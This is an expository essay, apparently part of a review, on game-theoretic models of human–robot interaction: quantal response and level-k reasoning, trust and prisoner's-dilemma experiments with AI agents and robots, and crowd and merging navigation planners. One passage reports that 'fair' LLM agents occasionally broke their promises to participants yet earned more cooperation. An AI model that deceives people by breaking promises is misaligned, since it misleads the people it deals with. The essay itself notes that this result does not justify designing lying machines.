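A player who always best responds will defect in every prisoner's dilemma, however small the gain. *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions* tested this with three versions of the force game. Mutual defection was the only Nash equilibrium in all three. The versions differed only in how much extra force the first player faced for departing from this equilibrium.

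Mutual defection was the most common outcome in every version. But the first player defected more often when departing from the equilibrium meant a larger loss, and less often when it meant a smaller one. This shift was highly significant, although, judging by the statistics, there were only eight pairs. The second player's behaviour did not change significantly. Exact Nash equilibrium predicts no change for either player.

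A *quantal response equilibrium* predicts the shift. In this equilibrium, each player has correct beliefs about how likely the other is to take each action, uses them to work out the expected payoff of their own actions, and then chooses with the same noisy-choice rule used to infer payoffs from behaviour. As the rationality parameter $\beta$ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. At $\beta=1$, a player defects 73 per cent of the time when defecting gains 1 point and 88 per cent of the time when it gains 2, whereas a player who always best responds would defect every time for either gain.

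Suppose the person at the doorway thinks the robot will wait with probability 0.9. Going is worth 4.5 to her on average and waiting 1.1, a difference of 3.4. She goes with probability 0.97 if $\beta$ is 1, but only 0.66 if $\beta$ is 0.2.

In a quantal response equilibrium, the person's belief about how often the robot waits must also be correct. If both players have a $\beta$ of 0.2, there is only one equilibrium. The person goes 55 per cent of the time and the robot 51 per cent, so they block each other in 28 per cent of encounters. The robot waits only 49 per cent of the time, so a person who believes it waits nine times out of ten is not in equilibrium. At $\beta=1$ there are three equilibria. In the one that most favours the person, she goes 96 per cent of the time and the robot 14 per cent.

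Noisy choice also makes a person more likely to go when she is in a hurry, whereas the mixed Nash equilibrium oddly predicts that hurry makes no difference. With $\beta$ at 0.2, raising her payoff for going first from 5 to 8 raises her probability of going from 0.55 to 0.63. Similarly, in the force experiment, the player whose costs changed was the one whose behaviour changed.

However, the first player chose positions right next to the defecting end less often than the model predicted. The fit improved when the researchers included where players tended to go in the first trial of each set, before the players had learned anything about the forces. People therefore seem to start from habit and adjust only partway towards the positions with the best payoff.

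Players also seem to adjust between trials more than within them. In over 77 per cent of trials, they finished within 1.6 centimetres of their starting sideways position. A simulated learner that became more likely to repeat actions with good results reproduced the shifts between the three versions. The experiment is thus good evidence that people learn from repeated encounters, but little support for the feedback equilibria of shared steering, in which each player responds to the other from moment to moment.

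*Level-k* reasoners best respond exactly, but they assume their partner reasons one level below them, which can be wrong. Suppose a level-0 player at the doorway flips a coin. A level-1 person then expects 2.5 from going and 1.5 from waiting, so she goes. A level-1 robot expects 2 from going and 1.5 from waiting, so it goes too. Level-2 players expect the other player to go, so they wait. Two level-1 players collide and two level-2 players both wait, but a level-1 player and a level-2 player both get through.

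A level-k model without noise would not have predicted the shift in the force game. As long as defecting is the best reply to anything the partner does, players at every level above 0 defect, no matter how much payoff they would lose by cooperating. This does not rule out shallow reasoning at a doorway, where the best action depends on what the other agent does.

### Playing for points against software

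The force games don't show whether people care about the other player's payoff, a question economists have long studied with games for money. In the *trust game*, one player can send money to another, who typically receives triple the amount and decides how much to return. A receiver who cares only about their own earnings returns nothing, so a sender who expects this sends nothing. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments, in which people sent about half of their money on average. A model that counts only a person's own earnings is therefore inaccurate even when both players are people.

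The models may be more accurate when the other player is a machine. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States from an earlier study. Each played one game online with either another person or an AI agent. The agent cooperated as often as people in the same role had with each other.

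In one study, some participants played a trust game and others played a prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, the first player could end the game at once, which gave both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player could then return the trust, which gave both players 70 points, or take 100 points and leave the first player with none.

| Choice | US, with a person | US, with an AI agent | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI agent |
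|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player trusts | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Second player returns the trust | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The second player's choice is the most informative because it does not depend on beliefs. The second player already knows that the first has trusted them and only has to decide who gets what. Someone who puts a weight $w$ on the other's points returns the trust if

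$$70 + 70w > 100, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w > \tfrac{3}{7}.$$

Three quarters of the Americans acted as though they put at least this much weight on a person's points, but only a third did so for an agent's points. A designer who measured how much Americans care about each other and used that weight in a robot's model of them would probably overestimate how kindly they would treat the robot.

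People in Japan who took advantage of a cooperative agent also reported more guilt than people in the United States who did so, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Karpus and colleagues describe this kind of exploitation as absent in Japan, but their data don't support a claim that strong. The second players in Japan returned an agent's trust 10 percentage points less often than a person's. That gap was not statistically significant, but a small real difference could easily produce it. The data better support the claim that the gap was smaller in Japan than in the United States, though this difference between the countries was significant in the trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. The Japanese participants played in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, and people may feel differently about AI agents now.

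### Why kind machines get exploited, and when they do not

People may exploit an artificial agent because its points go to nobody, so it seems to have nothing to lose. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, tested an agent that acted on behalf of a human. In single games of the prisoner's dilemma, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person. In repeated games, even though the agent represented a human, they cooperated less with it and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate. A sign on a delivery robot saying that a customer is waiting may therefore encourage less cooperation than its designer hopes.

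The machine's behaviour also matters. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran prisoner's dilemmas with 1,152 people and agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing. The researchers gave each agent one of three personalities. Selfish agents looked after themselves, cooperative ones tried to help the participant, and fair ones balanced both interests, slightly favouring their own.

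People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, and significantly less with selfish or cooperative agents. The cooperative agents kept all their promises, while the fair ones occasionally broke theirs. The main results stayed the same in a separate condition where the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a machine. This suggests that people took advantage of the cooperative agents at least partly because those agents were always kind, not only because they were machines.

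The three kinds of agent differed in how they talked and what they aimed for as well as in how often they broke promises, so the experiment cannot show that broken promises caused the cooperation, or that robots should be designed to lie occasionally. Wang and colleagues also found that people's beliefs about what other participants did predicted their own cooperation better than anything else in the survey. People who met cooperative agents were split over whether others would repay the kindness or exploit it, while those who met fair agents mostly expected others to cooperate.

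People cooperate more with a partner that cooperates than with one that is unpredictable. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports an experiment in which people played repeatedly with a programmed partner. Compared with a partner that chose at random, the odds that people cooperated were 2.3 times as high with one that always cooperated, 2.5 times as high with one that played *tit for tat* (copying the other player's last move), and a little over half as high with one that always defected.

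These responses are compatible with self-interest, because cooperating in a repeated game can earn a player more points than defecting. Suppose that mutual cooperation brings each player 70 points a round, mutual defection brings 30, and defecting against a cooperator brings 100. If the partner responds to one defection by defecting in every later round, a player who cares only about points should keep cooperating whenever the chance of another round is above 3/7. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports high cooperation when 126 people played such games with a chatbot. Because self-interest can also produce this cooperation, it is weak evidence that people care about the machine.

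Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) compared people's behaviour with a theoretical threshold for cooperation in repeated games. The threshold predicted choices better when people played against an algorithm that maximised its profits. Standard game theory may therefore describe people more accurately when they face a machine that behaves as the theory assumes.

People have less reason not to exploit machines that are required always to cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that such a requirement could make exploiting AI systems normal. It cites an evolutionary model in which a population adapts to programmed agents and becomes less cooperative when the agents seem cooperative enough.

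### Games with physical robots

These partners were all software, and people might treat a robot with a body differently because they can see what happens to it. In *Reciprocity in Human-Robot Interaction*, participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a small version of the Ultimatum Game with robot and human partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated more with humans than with the robot but reciprocated about equally with both. In the Ultimatum Game, most people were fairer to the human.

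A model can represent this pattern by having the person put less weight on a robot's payoff than on a human's, while keeping the same tendency to reciprocate. A fixed weight cannot represent reciprocity by itself, because a reciprocal person puts more weight on the other's payoff after kind treatment and less after unkind treatment. Most game-theoretic planners and controllers keep a person's payoffs fixed during an encounter, so they leave out reciprocity.

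In the *dictator game*, one player divides the money and the other has no say, so there is no room for reciprocity or strategy. In *Effects of morality and reputation on sharing behaviors in human-robot teams*, participants watched videos of their partners before dividing the money. They gave humans 27.5 on average and robots 10.6. A purely selfish player would have given nothing to either, so the selfish model is wrong on average even in this game. But the amounts varied widely from person to person, and a robot on video is closer to a software partner than to a machine blocking a corridor.

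### From laboratory games to the doorway

The force games and the economic games leave out different parts of an ordinary encounter with a robot. People in the force games felt their own costs but did not know that they were affecting a partner. In the economic games, the researchers told people exactly what each choice would mean for both players. Karpus and colleagues also tested whether participants in Japan had understood the game, and 19 per cent of those who logged in failed, although some may have been bots.

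A pedestrian gets no such explanation and has to guess whether waiting matters to a delivery robot. Many would probably guess that it doesn't. The American participants returned an agent's trust only 34 per cent of the time, even though the instructions described it as an AI being developed to care about outcomes much as people do. People might show even less consideration to a robot without that introduction. But seeing a robot stuck in the rain could also make people kinder than a line of text does, and the games don't show which effect is stronger.

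Drivers in the steering simulator and people wearing the wrist exoskeleton saw no payoffs, and Nash models described their behaviour reasonably well. But the researchers estimated each person's costs from behaviour in those same tasks, so the fit does not show that a designer could have specified the right payoffs beforehand.

Players in the force dilemma chose at random at the start of each set and took about ten trials to develop a clear preference for defecting. An equilibrium therefore describes someone who uses the same exoskeleton every day better than it describes someone who meets a delivery robot for the first time. For a first meeting, a designer would do better to model people's habits, such as walking on one side of a corridor or letting others out before going in.

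The force study's best-fitting values of $\beta$ were 2.14 for the first player and 3.04 for the second. As in the corridor example, these values have meaning only relative to the scale of the payoffs, so a $\beta$ from a laboratory game needs to be fitted again before it is used in a robot's planner.

Exploitation also does more harm in some games than in others. A second player who keeps everything in the trust game reduces the two players' total from 140 points to 100. A person who always walks through the doorway ahead of a waiting robot produces the highest total, 7, though the robot never goes first. How much a designer should worry about people exploiting a polite robot therefore depends on the robot's task.

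Behaviour on the road resembles the laboratory results in one way. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human drivers were more likely to refuse right of way to an autonomous vehicle than to another human driver. They treat this as the same reluctance to cooperate with machines. Drivers' expectations could also explain it, because a driver who is sure that the autonomous car will brake has good reason to go first, however much they care about its passengers.

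One explanation requires the model to put a lower weight on the robot's payoff, and the other requires it to change the person's belief about how the robot will behave. Researchers could separate the two explanations in the trust game because the second player already knew what the first had done. On the road, researchers would need to ask drivers what they expected the car to do, or study drivers who have already seen it stop.

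## Arguments for and against game theory as a model of the interaction

A game can represent either explanation of why drivers refuse to give way to autonomous vehicles. Critics doubt that people reason the way game-theoretic models assume, and some prefer simpler or quite different models. How much their objections matter depends on what the designer wants to use the game for.

### Prediction, control and judgement

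A designer can use a game-theoretic model to predict what people will do, choose what the robot does, or judge whether an outcome is fair and efficient. An objection to one use may not apply to the others.

A robot's controller can work well even if its game model predicts people's behavior incorrectly. For example, a drone that plans as though a person were trying to hit it may keep a sensible distance from someone who barely notices it. To assess the controller, the designer should compare its safety and performance with those of a simpler one.

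Judging an outcome doesn't require a theory of how people choose. If a person and a robot block each other at a doorway, the delay is wasteful whether the person was reasoning strategically or not paying attention. But judging fairness requires payoffs that show how much each outcome matters to one party compared with another, and a model can predict a person's choices correctly without them.

### The freezing robot

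The main argument for game models is that people react to robots. Many robots forecast where people will walk and then plan a path around the forecasts. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how this fails in a crowd. The robot is unsure where each person will be, so it has to avoid a region around each forecast, and the regions grow as it looks further ahead. In a dense enough crowd, these regions cover every way forward, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

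*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) notes that more accurate forecasts of each individual do not stop a robot from freezing in a crowd. Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 2.8 metres wide. Each person is 0.6 metres wide, with 0.6 metres between them and 0.5 metres between each person and the nearest wall. The robot is 0.8 metres wide, so a perfect forecast of how they would walk without it shows no way through. If each person moves 10 centimetres towards the wall, the robot fits between them. It can find this path only if it considers how they would respond to its approach.

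This is a good argument for modelling people's reactions, but it does not show that the model has to be a game. *SICNav* (2023) describes an alternative in which the robot assigns probabilities to everyone's paths, including its own, and looks for paths that are unlikely to overlap, without requiring anyone to have a payoff or play an equilibrium.

Planners that count on people's cooperation can also fail. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) points out that methods for predicting and planning together often take cooperation for granted. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested this assumption with 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Two people at a time built towers of blocks at small tables while a robot moved among the tables, supposedly to monitor their progress. The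 robot used the same controller throughout, with five ways of handling people:

- It ignored them.
- It assumed that they would stand still.
- It assumed that they would keep their current speed and direction.
- It predicted their paths with a neural network.
- It planned their paths together with its own, on the assumption that they would help to avoid a collision.

The cooperative method did no better than the simpler ones. People often failed to return the robot's cooperation, which made its navigation worse. They may have seen little reason to make room for a robot that was only checking on them.

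This result counts against assuming cooperation, but Stratton and colleagues did not test a game with separate payoffs. Such a game can represent a person who won't step aside, so the result could be a reason to use one. The game would still have to outperform simple forecasts, which do surprisingly well. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, tested a state-of-the-art predictor on a real robot. The predictor forecast people's movements accurately, yet the robot was no safer or more efficient than when it assumed everyone would keep a constant velocity. A slow robot that replans often can probably correct a poor forecast before it does much harm.

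### Making conflicts visible and checking for bad incentives

Separate payoffs also show who gains and who loses. Stratton and colleagues found that more efficient navigation by the robot often came at the expense of people's efficiency and comfort. They measured how many goals per second the robot and each person reached, and the average of the two. If the robot gains 0.02 goals per second and a person loses 0.02, the average does not change, so a designer who looked only at the average would miss the person's loss.

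Equilibrium calculations can expose a bad incentive before anyone builds the robot, such as the reward for holding back in Zou and colleagues' carrying controller. The calculations are only as reliable as the assumed payoffs, but they give the designer a specific behaviour to test for.

### Dragan's reasons for not solving the full game

Game theorists usually start by asking what each player would do at an equilibrium. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, by Anca Dragan, starts with a full two-player game but gives three reasons not to assume that people solve it:

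- Solving it takes too much computation.
- When the players' rewards differ, the game has many equilibria, and the robot doesn't know which one the person is using.
- Even without these problems, it would be a poor model of how people make everyday decisions.

Multiple equilibria are still a problem, but different rewards are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. Two people with identical payoffs have two equilibria when they walk toward each other, because they can pass on the left or on the right. The cursor game of Chasnov and colleagues had different payoffs but only one Nash equilibrium. The other two reasons have become weaker in some settings.

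### Are the payoffs stable?

Equilibrium calculations usually treat each player's payoffs as fixed, but a person's payoffs may change with how their partner behaves. People in the wrist-exoskeleton study appeared to care less about error when the robot helped more, and people who reciprocate put more weight on a partner's payoff after that partner treats them kindly.

A defender of game models can reply that payoffs only have to stay roughly the same for the few seconds that the robot plans ahead, after which the robot can estimate them again. This is a reasonable defence of a controller, but it weakens the model as an explanation, because hardly any behaviour could count against the model if an engineer can choose new weights after every change in behaviour. A fair test would fix the weights, change the robot's behaviour and see whether the model predicts the person's response.

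The robot's payoffs may be wrong too. Suppose a designer has tested a delivery robot only in offices, so its payoff function doesn't mention hospital stretchers. A robot that follows the function literally will treat a stretcher like any other obstacle. Dragan describes a method in which the robot treats the written function as evidence of what the designer wanted. The robot infers which goals would have led the designer to write that function for the environments they had in mind, and remains uncertain about anything those environments did not include. The method reduced the harm from badly specified payoffs, even when the designer had left out an important feature such as dangerous terrain.

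### Does each side anticipate the other?

A player in a game may need to work out what the other will do several steps ahead, but people often don't look that far. Dragan describes research on handovers that modeled people as taking an object in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist an arm or change their grip to put it down.

Suppose a robot hands a person a mug, and the person can take it with either of two grips. The first grip causes 1 unit of discomfort at the handover and 8 at the shelf, while the second causes 2 at the handover and 1 at the shelf. Someone who thinks only about the handover picks the first grip and suffers 9 units in total instead of 3. If the robot turns the mug so that the second grip causes only 0.5 units at the handover, the same person picks that grip and suffers 1.5 in total.

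Only the robot needs a model of the other side's choice. Dragan's merging-car model uses a similar simplification, in which the driver responds to the car's plan without trying to influence it. The objection is therefore strong against a model in which both sides reason without limit, but weak against a game in which only the robot plans ahead. The robot can still choose badly if the person plans ahead too, for example by slowing down early to make the robot hurry.

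### Does behaviour settle at an equilibrium?

Dragan's doubt about everyday decisions applies most clearly to first meetings, when people have had no chance to practise, unlike in the force games.

A robot can allow for errors in its model of a person by correcting the model as it goes. Dragan describes an online study in which 234 people and a robot avatar worked together to visit a set of targets as quickly as possible. The robot calculated the best joint plan as though the person were a perfect partner. In one condition, it kept to its part of the plan whatever the person did. In another, it calculated a new joint plan after every target the person reached, and the teams finished significantly faster. A robot that also predicted the person's next target did better still.

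The perfect-partner model predicted people inaccurately in all of these conditions, but it became more useful once the robot updated its plan frequently instead of relying on the original one. This result supports using a game's solution as a temporary guide for the robot, but it doesn't show that people were at an equilibrium. It also leaves open whether a simpler rule with equally frequent updates would have worked as well. Because the participants shared a goal, the study provides little evidence about conflicts such as merging in traffic.

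### Can the robot compute the answer in time?

The objection that game-theoretic models require too much computation has weakened more than any other since 2017, but only for approximate solutions. In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, Benjamin Christie and Dylan Losey compared exact and approximate methods for games between two simulated players. The exact solution for a driving game of 30 time steps took more than an hour to compute. They could not compute one for two robot arms sharing a workspace, because that game had 26 state variables.

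Their own method starts with a linear-quadratic approximation, which the robot can solve quickly, and then improves the plan by random search. An inner loop tries small changes to the person's actions, looking for ones that raise the robot's cost, while an outer loop tries small changes to the robot's actions to lower it. Both loops sometimes accept a worse change so that the search can leave a solution that is only locally best. The method ran fast enough to control a real drone around people, and in the simulated driving and arm tasks it found better plans than linear-quadratic approximations alone.

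A search that stops after a fixed number of tries is faster but may miss the person's most damaging action, leaving the robot unprotected against it. Estimating unknown payoffs or comparing several equilibria adds computation. Dragan's first reason therefore still holds for the full game, but it no longer rules out using a game in a robot's controller.

### Whose payoff the robot carries

Another objection is that the robot is an instrument of whoever owns, made or hired it, and not really a player itself. Dragan writes that an automated car has the same objective as its passenger. This is a useful starting point, but the passenger may want to arrive early while the manufacturer wants to avoid lawsuits, and a delivery company may want its robots to complete more trips than any one customer cares about.

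The objection changes little for a controller that plans two seconds ahead, because the designer can put the owner's interests into the robot's payoff function and the equations stay the same. The objection matters more for choices the company makes before the robot interacts with anyone.

A model of one robot and one pedestrian leaves out the companies that choose how robots behave. Suppose a company can sell robots that insist on going first at doorways or robots that always wait. As in the doorway's mixed equilibrium, insisting has the higher payoff as long as fewer than 3/5 of the people and robots they meet also insist. If companies keep choosing the type with the higher payoff, insistent robots spread until they block each other so often that both types get 1.6, which is less than the 2 a robot gets by letting someone else through. The companies are the players in this game, and a rule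 that every robot must brake for people would change their choices as well as the robot's.

The objection is strongest when the game is used to judge fairness. The robot's payoff of 4 should then represent a benefit to somebody. Delivering a patient's medicine sooner may justify making a pedestrian wait, but the pedestrian has a better case for going first if the robot's going first only raises the company's revenue. Both situations could have the same payoff table, so the designer needs to state whose interests the numbers represent.

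### Rival ways to plan a merge

To compare game theory with other models, suppose an automated car on a ramp and a human driver on the main road would reach the merge point at the same moment. Each can keep its speed or brake. The table lists the driver's delay and then the car's, both in seconds, and counts a crash as a delay of 100 seconds for each.

| | Car keeps its speed | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|
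| Driver keeps speed | (100, 100) | (0, 4) |
| Driver brakes | (1, 0) | (3, 6) |

The car loses more by yielding because it is on a short ramp. Both orders of merging are Nash equilibria. A second version of the case swaps all the delays, so yielding alone delays the driver by 4 seconds and the car by only 1.

| Approach | Assumption about the driver | Car's choice | Car's choice with delays swapped |
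|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, then plan | Keeps speed whatever the car does | Brake | Brake |
| Worst-case game | May do whatever is worst for the car | Brake | Brake |
| General-sum game with the car leading | Brakes if the car keeps its speed | Keep speed | Keep speed |
| Team reasoning | Does their part in the order with the least total delay | Keep speed | Brake |
| Communication and perceived risk | Changes speed when a collision seems too likely | Depends on the driver's tolerance of risk | Depends on the driver's tolerance of risk |

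#### Predicting first and planning afterwards

A car that predicts the driver's path before planning its own treats that path as fixed, so it brakes even if the driver would have made room. The evidence on this approach is mixed. In Dragan's driving simulator, a car that expected drivers to respond earned more reward than one that treated them as obstacles. Among pedestrians, simple forecasts were competitive in experiments by Poddar and colleagues and by Stratton and colleagues. Modelling reactions may help more in merging, where the car has only a few seconds before the ramp ends, but no experiment reviewed here directly compared merging with moving among pedestrians.

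#### Planning for the worst case

*SICNav* notes that several planners for self-driving cars treat highway merging as a zero-sum game. This assumption is useful as a precaution but not as a description of drivers. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) distinguish people's *values*, which a system should satisfy as well as possible, from their critical *needs*, which it must never violate. They argue that a system should protect those needs against any conceivable human behaviour, including pessimistic cases.

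Engineers still have to decide which behaviour is conceivable. For aircraft, they can use physical limits, such as each plane's maximum thrust. Bajcsy and Fisac note that without a good model of people, the safest limits tend to be so pessimistic that the machine is overcautious even in ordinary encounters, as a worst-case safety monitor can be during a merge.

Christie and Losey let the designer limit the search for worst-case human actions to those within a chosen distance of a forecast. In simulations with one to ten people, wider limits led to fewer collisions but longer paths for the robot. The limits determine how much the robot relies on its forecast, so worst-case planning still requires a model of people.

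In their study with real people, 24 participants walked around a room to build a Lego tower while a drone circled the workspace. Each spent five minutes with a drone that used the new method and five with one that used an earlier approximate game solver. With the new method, the drone came within half a metre of the person significantly less often, and people felt safer. The number of circuits the drone completed did not differ significantly ($p = 0.14$). This is good evidence for the new solver over the old one, but both drones used game solvers, so the study doesn't show that worst-case planning beats a simple forecast with a wide safety margin. Christie and Losey tested driving only in simulation.

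#### Reasoning as a team

In *team reasoning*, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden helped to develop, each member asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will do?" They work out the best combination of actions for the group and do their part. A related idea, *joint intention*, adds a duty to keep the partner informed, for example by signalling if making room becomes impossible.

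Two players with the same payoffs can still settle on the worse of two outcomes. Suppose a driver and a car both want to minimise their total delay, and one merging order delays them by 1 second in total and the other by 4. The 4-second order is still a Nash equilibrium, because if only one of them changed their action, they would crash or both wait. A team reasoner rules it out because the group can choose the 1-second order.

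Team reasoning predicts that when the delays in the merge are swapped, the car should let the driver go first, while a self-interested leader would still keep its speed. Dragan's study with 234 people shows that a robot can work well by calculating a joint plan, but participants were told to pursue a common goal. The pairs in Braun and colleagues' force dilemma had little chance to think as a team because they did not know they were affecting each other. Neither study shows whether two strangers on a road see themselves as a team.

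#### Communicating through movement

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) object in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* that game models of traffic assume drivers maximise a payoff, leave out communication, and usually allow only a few discrete actions, such as merging or yielding. These objections apply to many merging models but not to game theory as a whole. Quantal response models allow mistakes, games of incomplete information can include signals such as the delivery robot's siren, and differential games have continuous actions.

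A deeper difference in their alternative is when people reconsider their plans. Each driver has a plan for their own movement and a rough belief about where the other vehicle will be. They keep to the plan until the perceived risk of a collision passes a personal threshold. They then look for a new plan that is safe enough, usually one close to the old plan, rather than the best response to everything the other driver might do. The other vehicle's movements serve as communication because they change the driver's belief.

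*A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) compared a version of this model with how nine pairs of people drove in a simple simulator. The drivers could accelerate or brake but not steer, and neither had right of way. They could communicate only through the movement of their vehicles. They were told to keep their initial speed and avoid a collision. Each pair completed 110 trials.

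The model reproduced several features of the data. People collided in 28 trials and the simulated drivers in 29. The average gap between the vehicles at the merge point was 4.5 metres for people and 4.8 for the model. In both, the vehicle on course to arrive first was more likely to merge first. The model also reproduced cases in which one driver did more than the other to avoid a collision, because the driver with the lower risk threshold acts sooner and the other can then carry on.

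Drivers tended to pick an acceleration, hold it for a while and then change it, as the model predicts. A linear-quadratic game predicts smoother adjustments, because its players respond continuously to every change in the vehicles' positions. This mismatch is evidence against using such a game to predict pedal movements. It is weaker evidence against using one to predict who goes first, since drivers could settle the order strategically and still use the pedals in steps.

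The model also produced errors that people did not make. In one condition for one pair, a simulated driver stopped completely in two of ten trials after both vehicles had started braking, but no human driver ever did. The researchers chose ten of the model's parameters by hand and fitted the drivers' risk thresholds to the same trials they used to evaluate the model. The close match is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction for new drivers would be.

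Siebinga and colleagues did not compare their model with a game fitted to the same drivers. A game could also predict that the vehicle ahead goes first, because the one behind can yield with less braking. An experiment that paid one driver more for arriving early, without changing the vehicles' speeds or positions, could help separate the explanations. If both drivers knew about the payment, team reasoning would predict that the better-paid driver goes first more often. In the risk model, the payment would matter only if it changed the drivers' planned speeds or the risks they were willing to take.
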